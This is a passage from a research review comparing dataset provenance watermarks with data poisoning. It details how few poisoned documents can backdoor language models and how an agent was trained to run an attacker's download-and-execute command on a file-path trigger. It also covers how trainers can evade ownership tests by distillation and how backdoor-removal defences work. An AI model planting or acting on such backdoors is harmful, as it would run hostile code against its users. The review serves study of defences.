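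If "primarily" and "occurs" are a secret pair, "the reaction occurs in the liver" could become "the reaction occurs primarily in the liver." The words don't have to be next to each other, since the test checks only whether both appear in the same example. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of edits with GPT-5.

To test a suspect model, they asked it 20,000 times to generate a question and answer. For each possible pair of words, they calculated how strongly the presence of one word correlated with the presence of the other. They then subtracted the same correlation in the original dataset:

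$$A_{ij} = C_{ij}^{\text{model}} - R_{ij}^{\text{original}}.$$

A pair counts as raised if $A_{ij}$ is at least 0.03. Suppose there are $N$ possible pairs, of which $K$ are raised, and the secret key contains $d$ pairs, of which $X$ are raised. If the model never trained on the marked data, the secret pairs are just a random sample of all the pairs. The p-value is the probability that such a sample would contain at least $X$ raised pairs:

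$$p = \Pr[Z \geq X], \qquad Z \sim \mathrm{Hypergeometric}(N, K, d).$$

For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 possible pairs are raised, 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should be raised by chance. Finding 25 would give a p-value below 0.001.

Like the test with random secret labels, this one has a false-alarm guarantee that holds for any unmarked model. Huang and colleagues also tried 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, and the false-alarm rate generally stayed at or below the chosen cut-off. But as with the green tokens, the guarantee is an average over keys, so an unlucky key could still flag an unmarked model.

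One study tested the mark on LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). After three passes of fine-tuning on marked questions alone, the median p-value over five runs was below 0.01 for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. At a cut-off of 0.05, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. Two other tests that use only generated text, both based on watermarked paraphrases, succeeded in 36 and 10 runs.

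A real developer would mix the questions with other data. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues added up to 50,000 research paper abstracts to the marked ARC-Challenge questions. The table gives median p-values by the share of marked tokens.

| Model | Marked text only | 3.3% marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.0078 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
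| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

Huang and colleagues describe the mark as effective when less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens are marked. At 3.3%, all four models give a significant result with a significance cut-off of 0.05, but LLaMA-3.2-3B does not meet the stricter cut-off of 0.01. At 0.7%, only the two larger models give a significant result. The experiments cover only fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues leave pretraining, where the marked text would usually be far more diluted, as an open problem.

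The edits do little damage to the data. Across five models, average accuracy on the marked questions differed from accuracy on the originals by 0.6 percentage points on MMLU and 0.4 on ARC-Challenge. An automated judge found that the correct answer stayed the same in 96% of the MMLU questions. The remaining 4% could still matter to a benchmark's publisher, since a few of the answers may now be wrong.

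### How much text an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, which had 260 billion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens. But 250 documents, totaling about 420,000 tokens, were enough to make their models write gibberish.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably garbled text, and the increase exceeded 200 in the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents.

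To see whether the finding applied to other payloads, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Similarly, when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the extra clean text they train on.

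However, gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous payload, a command that would download a program from an attacker's address and run it. They trained agents, which are models that act on a computer instead of only writing text.

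The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent by fine-tuning it on examples, training it on people's preferences, and then applying reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a target's computer without any action by the attacker. The path trigger worked equally well with paths absent from the poisoned documents.

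The most quoted result is a 92.7% success rate for the path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. This measure favours the attacker, because a prompt would count as a success about 81% of the time even if each response had only an independent 5% chance of containing the command. Hu and colleagues also report the share of individual responses that contained the command.

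| Model size (parameters) | Path trigger: at least 1 of 32 responses | Path trigger: each response | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 responses | Rare string: each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the runs sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the rate for at least one response in 32 ranged from 24% to 84%.

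Clean post-training didn't weaken the path trigger in the largest model. When the trigger was present, 48.7% of individual responses contained the command after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger. Poisoning had almost no effect on the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

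The results depended heavily on the form of the poisoned text. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7% result, while documents that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than something the model learned as fact.

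A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, and the study doesn't show that 250 could plant a backdoor like this one. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't test the stronger path trigger with so few documents.

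Attackers can also poison a model after pretraining. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make an agent run an attacker's code. They focus on the post-training supply chain, meaning what developers download to adapt a model, so clean pretraining data would not remove the danger.

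### Marks and attacks on the same terms

The table compares what the main experiments needed for a clear effect.

| Source | What they planted | Altered text | After later clean training | Secret input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Word pairs that occur together more often | 3.3% of fine-tuning tokens | Not tested | None |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Preference for green tokens | 500,000 tokens, repeated 8 times, in 10 billion | Post-training not tested | None |
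| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 tokens in up to 260 billion | Post-training not tested; a language switch slowly weakened | A trigger phrase |
| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command after a trigger | About 100 million tokens in 100 billion | Survived post-training | A file path or rare string |

Three of the pretraining experiments each used about half a million tokens of altered text. Souly and colleagues reliably planted a backdoor with it. Hu and colleagues got a weak one, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected nothing after a single pass, although their run was much shorter than Souly's longest. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but the amount of text clearly isn't the only factor. A likely reason is that every poisoned document in Souly's experiment reinforced the same simple link, while a watermark spreads a slight preference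 over a huge number of contexts.

Both marks and attacks seem to work better in larger models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the word-pair mark was still detectable in the larger models at dilutions that made it undetectable in the smaller ones. The attack by Hu and colleagues grew stronger with every increase in model size. Each study tested only a few models, none with more than nine billion parameters.

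Word pairs and green tokens are not backdoors, because the model has no trigger to respond to. The secret key is used only to interpret what the model writes or predicts, so someone who stole it could recognise the mark but couldn't use it to switch on a planted response.

Canaries fall in between. A model that remembers a random number has learned little that a thief could exploit. An invented fact is closer to a backdoor, because a question about it can bring out a planted answer. Unlike most triggers, the question needn't be secret, so an ordinary user who asks it may also get the false answer. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' study worked similarly, by presenting something untrue as fact in ordinary prose, but it made an agent run a command, whereas the owner's invented fact is meant to do no harm.

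If a few hundred documents are enough, a local newspaper or a single blogger could leave a detectable trace in a large model. So far, the evidence for such a small number comes from attacks with conspicuous text. Each of Souly's poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a newspaper would be unlikely to want to publish. *Winter Soldier* used less obvious changes but reports its budget as a share of the training data. If a mark always needed 0.005% of the tokens, marking a corpus of 260 billion tokens would mean altering 13 million, about 30 times as many as Souly's attack used. It is not yet known whether a subtle mark also needs only a fixed number of documents, and the answer may determine whether marking is worthwhile for small owners.

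Attackers have an easier task in one respect, because they can write as many documents as they like for the attack, while owners have to mark text that people still want to read. Souly and colleagues point out that as training sets grow, attackers have more places to plant text but need hardly any more of it. Larger training sets are also more likely to include small owners' work, with or without their permission.

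## Do defences against poisoning destroy provenance marks?

Many defences against poisoning also destroy provenance marks, because a defence that stops a model from learning a trigger, or makes it forget one, works the same way whoever planted the trigger. But results vary widely. In experiments on images, several defences erased a simple patch but left a faint, clean-label perturbation working, and most of them reduced the model's accuracy by several percentage points. A method designed to evade ownership tests defeated every test it was tried against, usually with a smaller loss of accuracy.

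### Four points at which a defence can act

A trainer who fears poisoned data can act before, during or after training, or when the finished model receives an input. Zhu and colleagues sort existing defences by these stages in their study of how trainers can escape ownership tests.

Before training, the trainer can filter the data. Meta-Sift, for example, looks for a subset of the dataset with no altered examples to train on. If the filter works, the second part of the two-part loss disappears, and nothing in training links the trigger to the payload. But the filter has to remove nearly every marked example. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images carry a mark, and a filter that keeps half of the dataset removes 95% of the marked images, the remaining 250 still make up 1% of the training data. Li and colleagues found that this is often enough for the mark to work.

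During training, the trainer can limit how much the model learns from any single example. Differentially private training does this by shortening each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adding random noise. With $B$ examples in a training step, the model moves along

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

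where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A few unusual examples then can't push the weights very far. The method comes with a guarantee: apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Zhu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 2, which gives a factor of about 7.4. For $k$ examples, however, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With thousands of marked images that all carry the same trigger, the guarantee no longer rules out anything.

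After training, the trainer can try to repair the model. I-BAU searches for a single perturbation $\delta$ that, added to many different images, does the most damage to the model's answers. It then retrains the model to give the right answers anyway:

$$\min_{\Theta} \max_{\delta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i + \delta), z_i\right).$$

A trigger is exactly this kind of perturbation, so the trainer doesn't need to know what it looks like.

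Finally, the trainer can clean the model's inputs instead of changing the model. ZIP passes each incoming image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which reconstructs the image without details that look out of place. If the trigger is one of those details, it never reaches the classifier. The backdoor remains in the weights, so anyone who can query the classifier directly can still activate it.

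### What nine defences did to the marks

Zhu and colleagues tested these four defences and five others on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images marked. One of the five, fine-pruning, removes half of the model's parameters and retrains the rest. The other four (NAD, BCU, ABD and IPRemoval) use forms of distillation, in which a second model learns from the first. The researchers ran each experiment three times and counted a backdoor watermark as detected if its VSR was above 30%. This threshold is close to the success rate the paired test needs with 100 images, about 33%.

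The table compares two marks. One is the BadNets checkerboard with false labels. The other is Narcissus, a published clean-label attack whose faint trigger is optimised to make models associate it with the target class.

| Defence | When it acts | BadNets VSR | Accuracy | Narcissus VSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 94.8% |
| Meta-Sift | Before training | 99.7% | 88.7% | 49.4% | 88.6% |
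| Differential privacy | During training | 76.7% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| Fine-pruning | After training | 99.4% | 86.2% | 43.8% | 86.6% |
| I-BAU | After training | 14.8% | 89.1% | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| NAD | After training | 3.1% | 89.9% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| BCU | After training | 1.6% | 92.8% | 61.7% | 92.3% |
| ABD | After training | 7.1% | 84.9% | 22.1% | 85.4% |
| IPRemoval | After training | 8.1% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 85.1% |
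| ZIP | On inputs | 79.9% | 82.4% | 53.2% | 83.5% |

Five of the nine defences lowered the BadNets mark's VSR below the 30% threshold, all of them by repairing or replacing the trained model. Of these, BCU reduced accuracy the least, by less than two percentage points. Only ABD brought the Narcissus mark below the threshold, and it reduced accuracy by more than nine points. Fine-pruning had the next-lowest VSR against Narcissus, averaging 43.8%, but its results varied so much between runs that some may have come close to 30%.

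Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the defences' assumptions. Meta-Sift performed poorly because 10% is a lot of marked data, and the few marked images it failed to filter out were enough to preserve the mark. Marking less data would make filtering easier but would also weaken the mark. I-BAU failed against Narcissus because it works well on noise-like patterns, which an optimised trigger doesn't resemble. ZIP also works best on noise, but the triggers in these tests had a clear structure that survived the reconstruction. NAD and BCU reuse many of the marked model's parameters, so they behave more like stronger fine-tuning than like training a new model.

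The comparison may underestimate what some trainers could do. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the trainer had no clean images from the same source as the dataset, so they gave I-BAU and fine-pruning 5,000 images from ImageNet instead. When they repeated the NAD tests with clean CIFAR-10 images equal to 5% of the dataset, NAD still failed against six of the study's 11 ownership tests, compared with eight without those images.

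Simpler measures were even less effective. Automatic data augmentation, which rotates or recolours the training images, left the BadNets mark at 100% and Narcissus at 67%. Penalising large weights, a common way to stop a model from memorising its data, raised Narcissus to 96%. Adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand small perturbations, cut Narcissus to 10% but left BadNets at 100% and lowered accuracy to about 85%. A trainer who doesn't know what kind of mark a dataset contains can't tell in advance which of these measures will help.

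The results also mean that a company that applies BCU or I-BAU as a routine precaution against attackers could erase a BadNets mark without knowing it existed. If the data's owner then tested for the mark and didn't find it, the negative result would show neither that the company never used the data nor that it tried to hide having done so.

### The stealthiest marks last longest

Zhu and colleagues ran the same nine defences against marks that cause no misclassification. Isotope, for instance, blends a faint copy of an unrelated picture into some of the training images. The owner checks whether a suspect model is more confident about images blended in the same way. The researchers required a p-value below 0.01 for marks of this type.

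Isotope lost significance under seven of the nine defences, all except ZIP and ABD. This count overstates the damage, because Isotope's p-value was 0.003 before any defence, close enough to the limit that a slight weakening was enough to push it over. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, it would have survived Meta-Sift as well. ABD probably failed to remove the mark because it screens out inputs that might set off a backdoor, and Isotope never makes the model give a wrong answer.

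Counting the defences that defeated each mark gives a broader picture.

| Mark | How it works | Result without a defence | Defences that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch, false labels | VSR 100% | 5 of 9 |
| Untargeted, random labels | Visible patch, scattered labels | VSR 95.5% | 5 of 9 |
| Label-Consistent | Visible patch, correct labels | VSR 96.2% | 4 of 9 |
| Narcissus | Faint perturbation, correct labels | VSR 87.3% | 1 of 9 |
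| ML Auditor | Faint perturbation that lowers the loss | $p = 0.00007$ | 4 of 9 |
| Anti-Neuron Watermarking | Shifted colours that lower the loss | $p = 10^{-9}$ | 7 of 9 |
| Domain watermark | Correct answers on restyled images | $p = 10^{-22}$ | 7 of 9 |
| Isotope | Higher confidence on blended images | $p = 0.003$ | 7 of 9 |
| Radioactive data | Features shifted in a secret direction | $p = 0.003$ | 9 of 9 |

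Among the backdoor watermarks, the two clean-label marks held up better than the two that change labels, and the mark that is hardest to see held up best. The marks that cause no errors were mostly more fragile than the backdoor watermarks. A weak initial signal could explain the fragility of Isotope and radioactive data, but not that of the domain watermark, which began with a very strong signal. The two kinds of mark were tested differently, so the counts are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that an owner who chooses a mark that causes no errors, to protect honest users, may end up with one that is easier to erase.

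Narcissus survives existing defences because it was designed as an attack that could get past them, and a provenance mark that uses it has the same advantage. Owners who use such a mark rely on a weakness that security researchers are trying to fix, because attackers can use Narcissus too. A defence that reliably removed Narcissus would also remove any provenance mark built the same way.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

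Many trainers never run a specialised defence, but they do fine-tune their models on new data. Earlier studies often tested the durability of dataset marks mainly by fine-tuning, and the marks usually survived. Du and colleagues combined fine-tuning with random changes to the model's outputs and with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it. With 10% of the data marked, three marking methods lost at most 11.3% of their performance, while a fourth, a backdoor watermark, lost up to 40.9%. Zhu and colleagues argue that tests like these were too weak and gave owners a false sense of security.

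Fine-tuning can damage marks, however. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) studied five schemes for marking models rather than datasets. They trained classifiers on most of CIFAR-10 together with 200 trigger images, then fine-tuned them for 50 rounds on images they had held back. The four kinds of trigger were images with added noise, images with text written over them, photographs of house numbers, and adversarial examples.

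All five schemes weakened, including one with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the weights, and none was consistently better than the others. Marks that gave every trigger image the same label usually lasted longer than those that used several labels. Ngo and colleagues suggest that using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples to teach each one. It is a problem for owners that marks with several labels tend to fade sooner, because the random secret labels that make an ownership test statistically sound require more than one label.

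More surprisingly, a faded mark could come back. When the researchers retrained the fine-tuned models on the original clean images, without any triggers, some again gave the planted label for up to 100% of the trigger images. Recovery was most likely when the fine-tuning had used small steps, and clearest for the house numbers, which have little in common with the pictures in CIFAR-10. Marks made from overlaid text were harder to restore and sometimes got worse.

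Ngo and colleagues explain this with the loss landscape, which treats the loss as the height of a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Training on the original data and the triggers brings the model to a low point where the loss is small on both. Mild fine-tuning moves the model up the side of the surrounding valley, and retraining on the original data brings it back down. If fine-tuning has pushed the model into a different valley, retraining can't return it to the old low point.

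An owner could use this to strengthen a faint signal in a suspect model, but only with permission to retrain it, for example through a company's fine-tuning service or a neutral third party. Ngo and colleagues expect that only a previously marked model would respond to the triggers after such retraining. To use the result as proof, an owner would have to confirm that unmarked models retrained the same way do not respond.

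They also tried mixing some of the original images into the fine-tuning data, so that authorised users could adapt a model without losing its mark. This made the mark fade more slowly for some triggers on ResNet-18. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it generally didn't help, and in some cases the mark faded faster.

### Training a second model

Distillation is more dangerous to marks than fine-tuning because the second model can start from fresh weights. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues showed this in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), soon after Adi and colleagues had argued that a good model watermark would be hard to remove. They marked CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways, using the word "TEST" written on some images, a fixed noise pattern, and 100 abstract pictures like those Adi and colleagues used. They then trained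 new models on the marked models' outputs for other images of the same kind, without using the triggers or the true labels.

The share of triggers that produced the planted label fell from nearly 100% to 8.1% for the text, 3.4% for the noise and 20% for the abstract pictures. Accuracy fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. On handwritten digits, all three shares fell below 10%, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. The attack needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries, so it is difficult to prevent by limiting how often customers can use a model.

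Shafieinejad and colleagues overstate their result for the abstract pictures when they describe all the marks as fully removed. The copied model matched the labels of 20 of the 100 pictures, while guessing among ten labels would match about ten. If the owner had drawn each label independently at random, the chance of at least 20 matches by guessing would be about 0.002. An owner could still have had a case, depending on how the labels were chosen.

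Later schemes were designed to survive copying. One of the five that Ngo and colleagues tested, entangled watermark embedding, trains a model to represent triggers and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a copy can't easily learn one without the other. When they trained copies of ResNet-18 models on the models' answers to the original training images, the entangled mark still worked on 65% to 69% of images for three kinds of trigger, but on only 8.5% of images with overlaid text. Every other scheme dropped to zero on the noise triggers. The entangled mark lowered accuracy to about 82%, compared with 88% for an unmarked model. Retraining on the original data didn't restore lost marks in any of the copies, probably because a copy's weights settle in a different low-loss region from the original's.

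Zhu and colleagues designed an evasion method that exploits the same weakness. The trainer runs unrelated images through the model trained on the protected data, trains a second model only on the first model's answers, and deploys the second. Unrelated images almost never contain the owner's trigger, so the second model learns the first model's general skill but little of its marked behaviour.

This method defeated all 11 ownership tests in the study, nine based on marks and two that look for traces of unmarked data. On CIFAR-10, the highest VSR for any backdoor watermark was 4.6%, and the lowest p-value for any other test was 0.28. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for ten of the 11 and by 1.6 points for Label-Consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by between one and about three points. It fell by between five and six points on a set of abdominal scans, where ordinary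 photographs are a poorer substitute for the protected data.

The method also removed the entangled watermark, leaving a VSR below 5%, even though that scheme lets the owner control the first model's training. In another test, Zhu and colleagues told the owner which collection the unrelated images would come from. The owner took 500 pictures of tench, a fish, from that collection and added them to CIFAR-10 labelled "plane". The second model called 17.4% of tench pictures planes, which is more than for the other marks but still below the threshold.

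These experiments cover only image classifiers, and the trainer has to train two models instead of one. Even so, they mean an owner can't assume that a mark will survive a trainer who wants to remove it just because it survives fine-tuning, or even most published defences.

### Newer marks that claim to resist

Some designers have responded with marks that break the defences' assumptions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (NDSS security conference, 2026) that many defences look for a trigger that always leads to one answer. Their mark, DIP, spreads its effect over several answers. In one version, the owner gives 20% of the marked images one label and 80% another, then checks whether a suspect model divides its answers to triggered inputs in the same way. A second version leaves the model's top answer unchanged but makes a secret label the second most likely.

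Wang and colleagues marked only 1% of the data. They tested DIP on CIFAR-10 in 13 settings, including three kinds of data augmentation, three filters and four forms of robust training. The table gives the share of triggered images that produced the expected response after robust training, for DIP and, for comparison, the single-target watermark of Li and colleagues and the domain watermark. ABL and CBD exploit models' tendency to learn simple triggers early in training, while NONE looks for neurons that behave unusually linearly.

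| Robust training | Change in accuracy | Single-target mark | Domain watermark | DIP, two labels | DIP, second-most-likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | −5.7 points | 90.7% | 73.1% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| ABL | −0.6 points | 28.9% | 78.0% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| NONE | −7.0 points | 35.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% | 95.9% |
| CBD | −5.5 points | 2.9% | 78.3% | 76.6% | 92.4% |

DIP clearly survives ABL, NONE and CBD better than the single-target mark does, though the columns aren't fully comparable because either label counts as a success for DIP's two-label version. Filters also detected DIP poorly. ASSET, which is designed to rank marked images above clean ones, had an AUC of 0.87 for the single-target mark but 0.59 for the two-label version, not much better than guessing.

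In the last three settings, the data seller and the model trainer work together. In the first, the seller reveals DIP's target labels and the trainer uses adversarial training to disrupt them, but the expected response still appeared for 94.9% of triggered images. In the second, the seller filters the data with ASSET and the trainer uses CBD, and the response still appeared for 90.2%. In the third, one detector identified none of 20 marked models, and another caught 22.5% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

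None of the 13 settings includes the evasion method of Zhu and colleagues. DIP's unusual payload offers no obvious protection against it, since the planted pattern of answers still appears only when the input contains a trigger.

Two other details make DIP look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues report that every competing mark failed when the owner could see only labels. Yet after data augmentation, the single-target mark still worked on at least 93% of triggered images. The mark had survived, but the label-only test, already known to be unreliable, failed to detect it. The two-label version of DIP also runs two tests and keeps the smaller p-value. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. The researchers don't correct for this, though they saw no false alarms on the unmarked models they tried.

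*X-Mark*, the clean-label watermark for medical images, has a narrower claim to resistance. Its designers acknowledge that recent work, including the study by Zhu and colleagues, has shown that existing marks are vulnerable. They tested their own mark on chest X-rays against only fine-tuning and pruning. For fine-tuning, they retrained the model's final layers for up to 100 rounds and froze the rest, so the retraining couldn't remove anything most of the network had learned. For pruning, they disabled up to 98% of the units in the last convolutional layer. Accuracy gradually fell, but the mark's success rate stayed at 100%.

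If pruning can't reduce the success rate at all, the model may not have learned the response from the marked data. Here, part of the response seems to come from elsewhere. Adding the mark to an X-ray raised an unmarked model's probability of the target label by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.84 for a marked model. With a margin of 0.25 and 100 images, the ownership test did not flag the unmarked model (p = 0.41). But the average rise was slightly above the margin, so if it stayed the same, a test with a little over 5,000 images would wrongly flag this model. The designers suspect that their perturbations resemble features that a classifier learns from X-rays anyway.

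Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with a trigger designed to survive distillation. They again let the owner control the first model's training. The strongest version of the trigger still worked on 94.4% of images after the evasion method, but it also worked on 92.9% of images in a model that had never seen the marked data. Limiting the trigger to smaller changes cut the unmarked model's response to 10.0%, but the mark then worked poorly even in the model trained on it, with a VSR of 12.9%.

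## Can a defence remove malicious backdoors and leave provenance marks intact?

Some defences remove malicious backdoors but leave certain provenance marks working. The evidence so far suggests these marks survive because they work differently from the backdoors, not because they serve a different purpose. A defence can also disable every trigger, whoever planted it, and then give each owner a new mark that works only on artificial inputs. This has succeeded in experiments on image classifiers that several parties trained together, but it needs more cooperation than most dataset owners can expect.

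### Learning something new in order to forget

The designers of *BackFlush* wanted to remove unknown backdoors from a language model without destroying its owner's watermark. They acknowledge that such a watermark may itself be a backdoor, with a licensing message as its payload. Their defence relies on an effect they observed in backdoored models. When they taught such a model some harmless new material and then made it unlearn that material, the old backdoors disappeared too. The defence has three steps:

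1. Train the suspect model and a clean model on examples with an invented trigger, and compare their losses at the start. A backdoored model begins with a lower loss, which the designers attribute to its having already learned to link triggers to unusual outputs.
2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, train the suspect model on auxiliary data (science questions) together with ordinary data (trivia questions).
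3. Make the model unlearn the auxiliary data while it continues to train on the ordinary data.

The designers tried two ways of unlearning. Gradient ascent reverses normal training on the auxiliary data by rewarding the model for a higher loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

The auxiliary loss has no upper limit, so the model can keep improving its total loss by giving ever worse answers, and these changes can damage other things it has learned.

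The rotation method changes how the model represents the auxiliary examples. The designers average the numbers in the model's last layer over all the tokens of an example, which gives a list $h$. They store the list from before unlearning, $h_0$, and train the model until $h$ points in the opposite direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + 1 - \cos(h, -h_0).$$

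The added term starts at about 2 and can't fall below 0, so the pressure to change stops once the representation has turned around.

The tests used versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen with backdoors whose payloads included hate speech and misinformation. The designers compared their method with seven earlier defences, including Locphylax from *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the range across the three models. Higher perplexity on simple stories indicates that a model lost more general ability.

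| Defence | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3–98.5% | 5.5–5.8 | Present |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4–2.3% | 9.2–11.4 | Lost |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.7–1.0% | 6.1–7.3 | Kept |
| Locphylax | 13.3–27.1% | 8.7–10.6 | Kept |
| BEEAR | 30.0–33.5% | 10.0–11.3 | Kept |
| Model-Merging | 20.2–27.2% | 13.1–15.2 | Lost |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.1–35.1% | 10.3–16.1 | Lost |
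| Information Conflicts | 35.8–50.1% | 8.4–11.2 | Lost |
| W2SDefense | 44.4–60.0% | 10.2–11.6 | Lost |
| SANDE | 47.1–57.2% | 9.2–13.1 | Lost |

Both variants removed nearly all the malicious behaviour, but only the rotation method also kept the watermark. Five of the seven earlier defences removed the watermark.

### Which watermark survived?

*BackFlush* does not name the watermark it used and reports only whether each model passed a yes-or-no check. A watermark that worked on every trigger before the defence and on only half of them afterwards might still pass. The paper also defines the watermark as one that resists fine-tuning and editing, which presupposes part of the durability the experiment is meant to show.

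The paper discusses three published watermarking schemes but describes none of them as a trigger with a payload. One of them, SelfHash, adds its signature as the model chooses words and doesn't change the weights. If the paper tested a scheme like that, the watermark's survival is little evidence that a backdoor watermark would also survive.

The results give reason to doubt the designers' explanation that rotation spares the watermark because it sends a weaker unlearning signal than gradient ascent. Rotation removed the malicious backdoors more thoroughly than gradient ascent did on all three models. A weaker signal could explain why rotation reduced general ability less, but not why a process that cut attack success below 1% would leave another backdoor of the same kind intact.

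The paper also has inconsistencies. One table lists BEEAR and Locphylax as defences that don't preserve watermarks, but both did in the results. The text describes versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion parameters, but the results are labelled 8 billion and 7 billion.

The detection step might also flag a model that contains only an owner's watermark. If a watermark is a backdoor, such a model might, like a poisoned one, learn a new trigger unusually easily, and the defender would then "clean" a model that nobody had attacked. The designers don't report testing this.

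A direct experiment would use the same method to plant two backdoors in one model, one with a harmful payload and one with an ownership message, and measure the success rate of each before and after the defence.

Lin and colleagues' work suggests that a defence would remove both malicious backdoors and provenance marks. They examined a Qwen model with a harmless backdoor, which made it begin its answers with "Aha" when the input contained the text "Current year: 2024". Acting as defenders who didn't know this trigger, they planted two more backdoors, both with the payload "What can I say". In the model's last layer, inputs with any of the three triggers then clustered together, well away from ordinary inputs.

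Lin and colleagues explain that the new payload tends to overwrite the old one, so the model comes to treat all the triggers alike. Locphylax strengthens this effect with an extra loss that pulls the representations of the planted triggers together. It then retrains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear, which also disables the unknown trigger. In their own tests, the average attack success rate fell to 4.41%.

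This procedure doesn't depend on whether the unknown payload is harmful, so a backdoor watermark would also be at risk, although Lin and colleagues didn't test one. In the *BackFlush* experiments, Locphylax left the watermark intact, which is another hint that this watermark wasn't an ordinary backdoor. The evidence is weak because Locphylax also left more of the malicious backdoors working there than in its designers' tests.

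### Some payloads are harder to remove

Removing one backdoor can also remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied which others are removed, using six language models containing up to eight backdoors of four kinds. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or output a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

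To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on text in which the backdoor's trigger was followed by the normal continuation. Twenty training steps were enough. They then measured the other backdoors. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so simple forgetting can't explain the changes.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters. But removing other kinds of backdoors almost always left the fixed-sentence backdoors working, and Bouger and colleagues saw the same resistance in all the models they studied.

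They looked for the reason in the models' internal activity. For each component $\ell$ of a model, they measured how much a removal changed its response to text with a given trigger, and averaged this over many texts to get $\bar{d}^{(\ell)}$. They compared two removals, $i$ and $j$, by adding up the differences:

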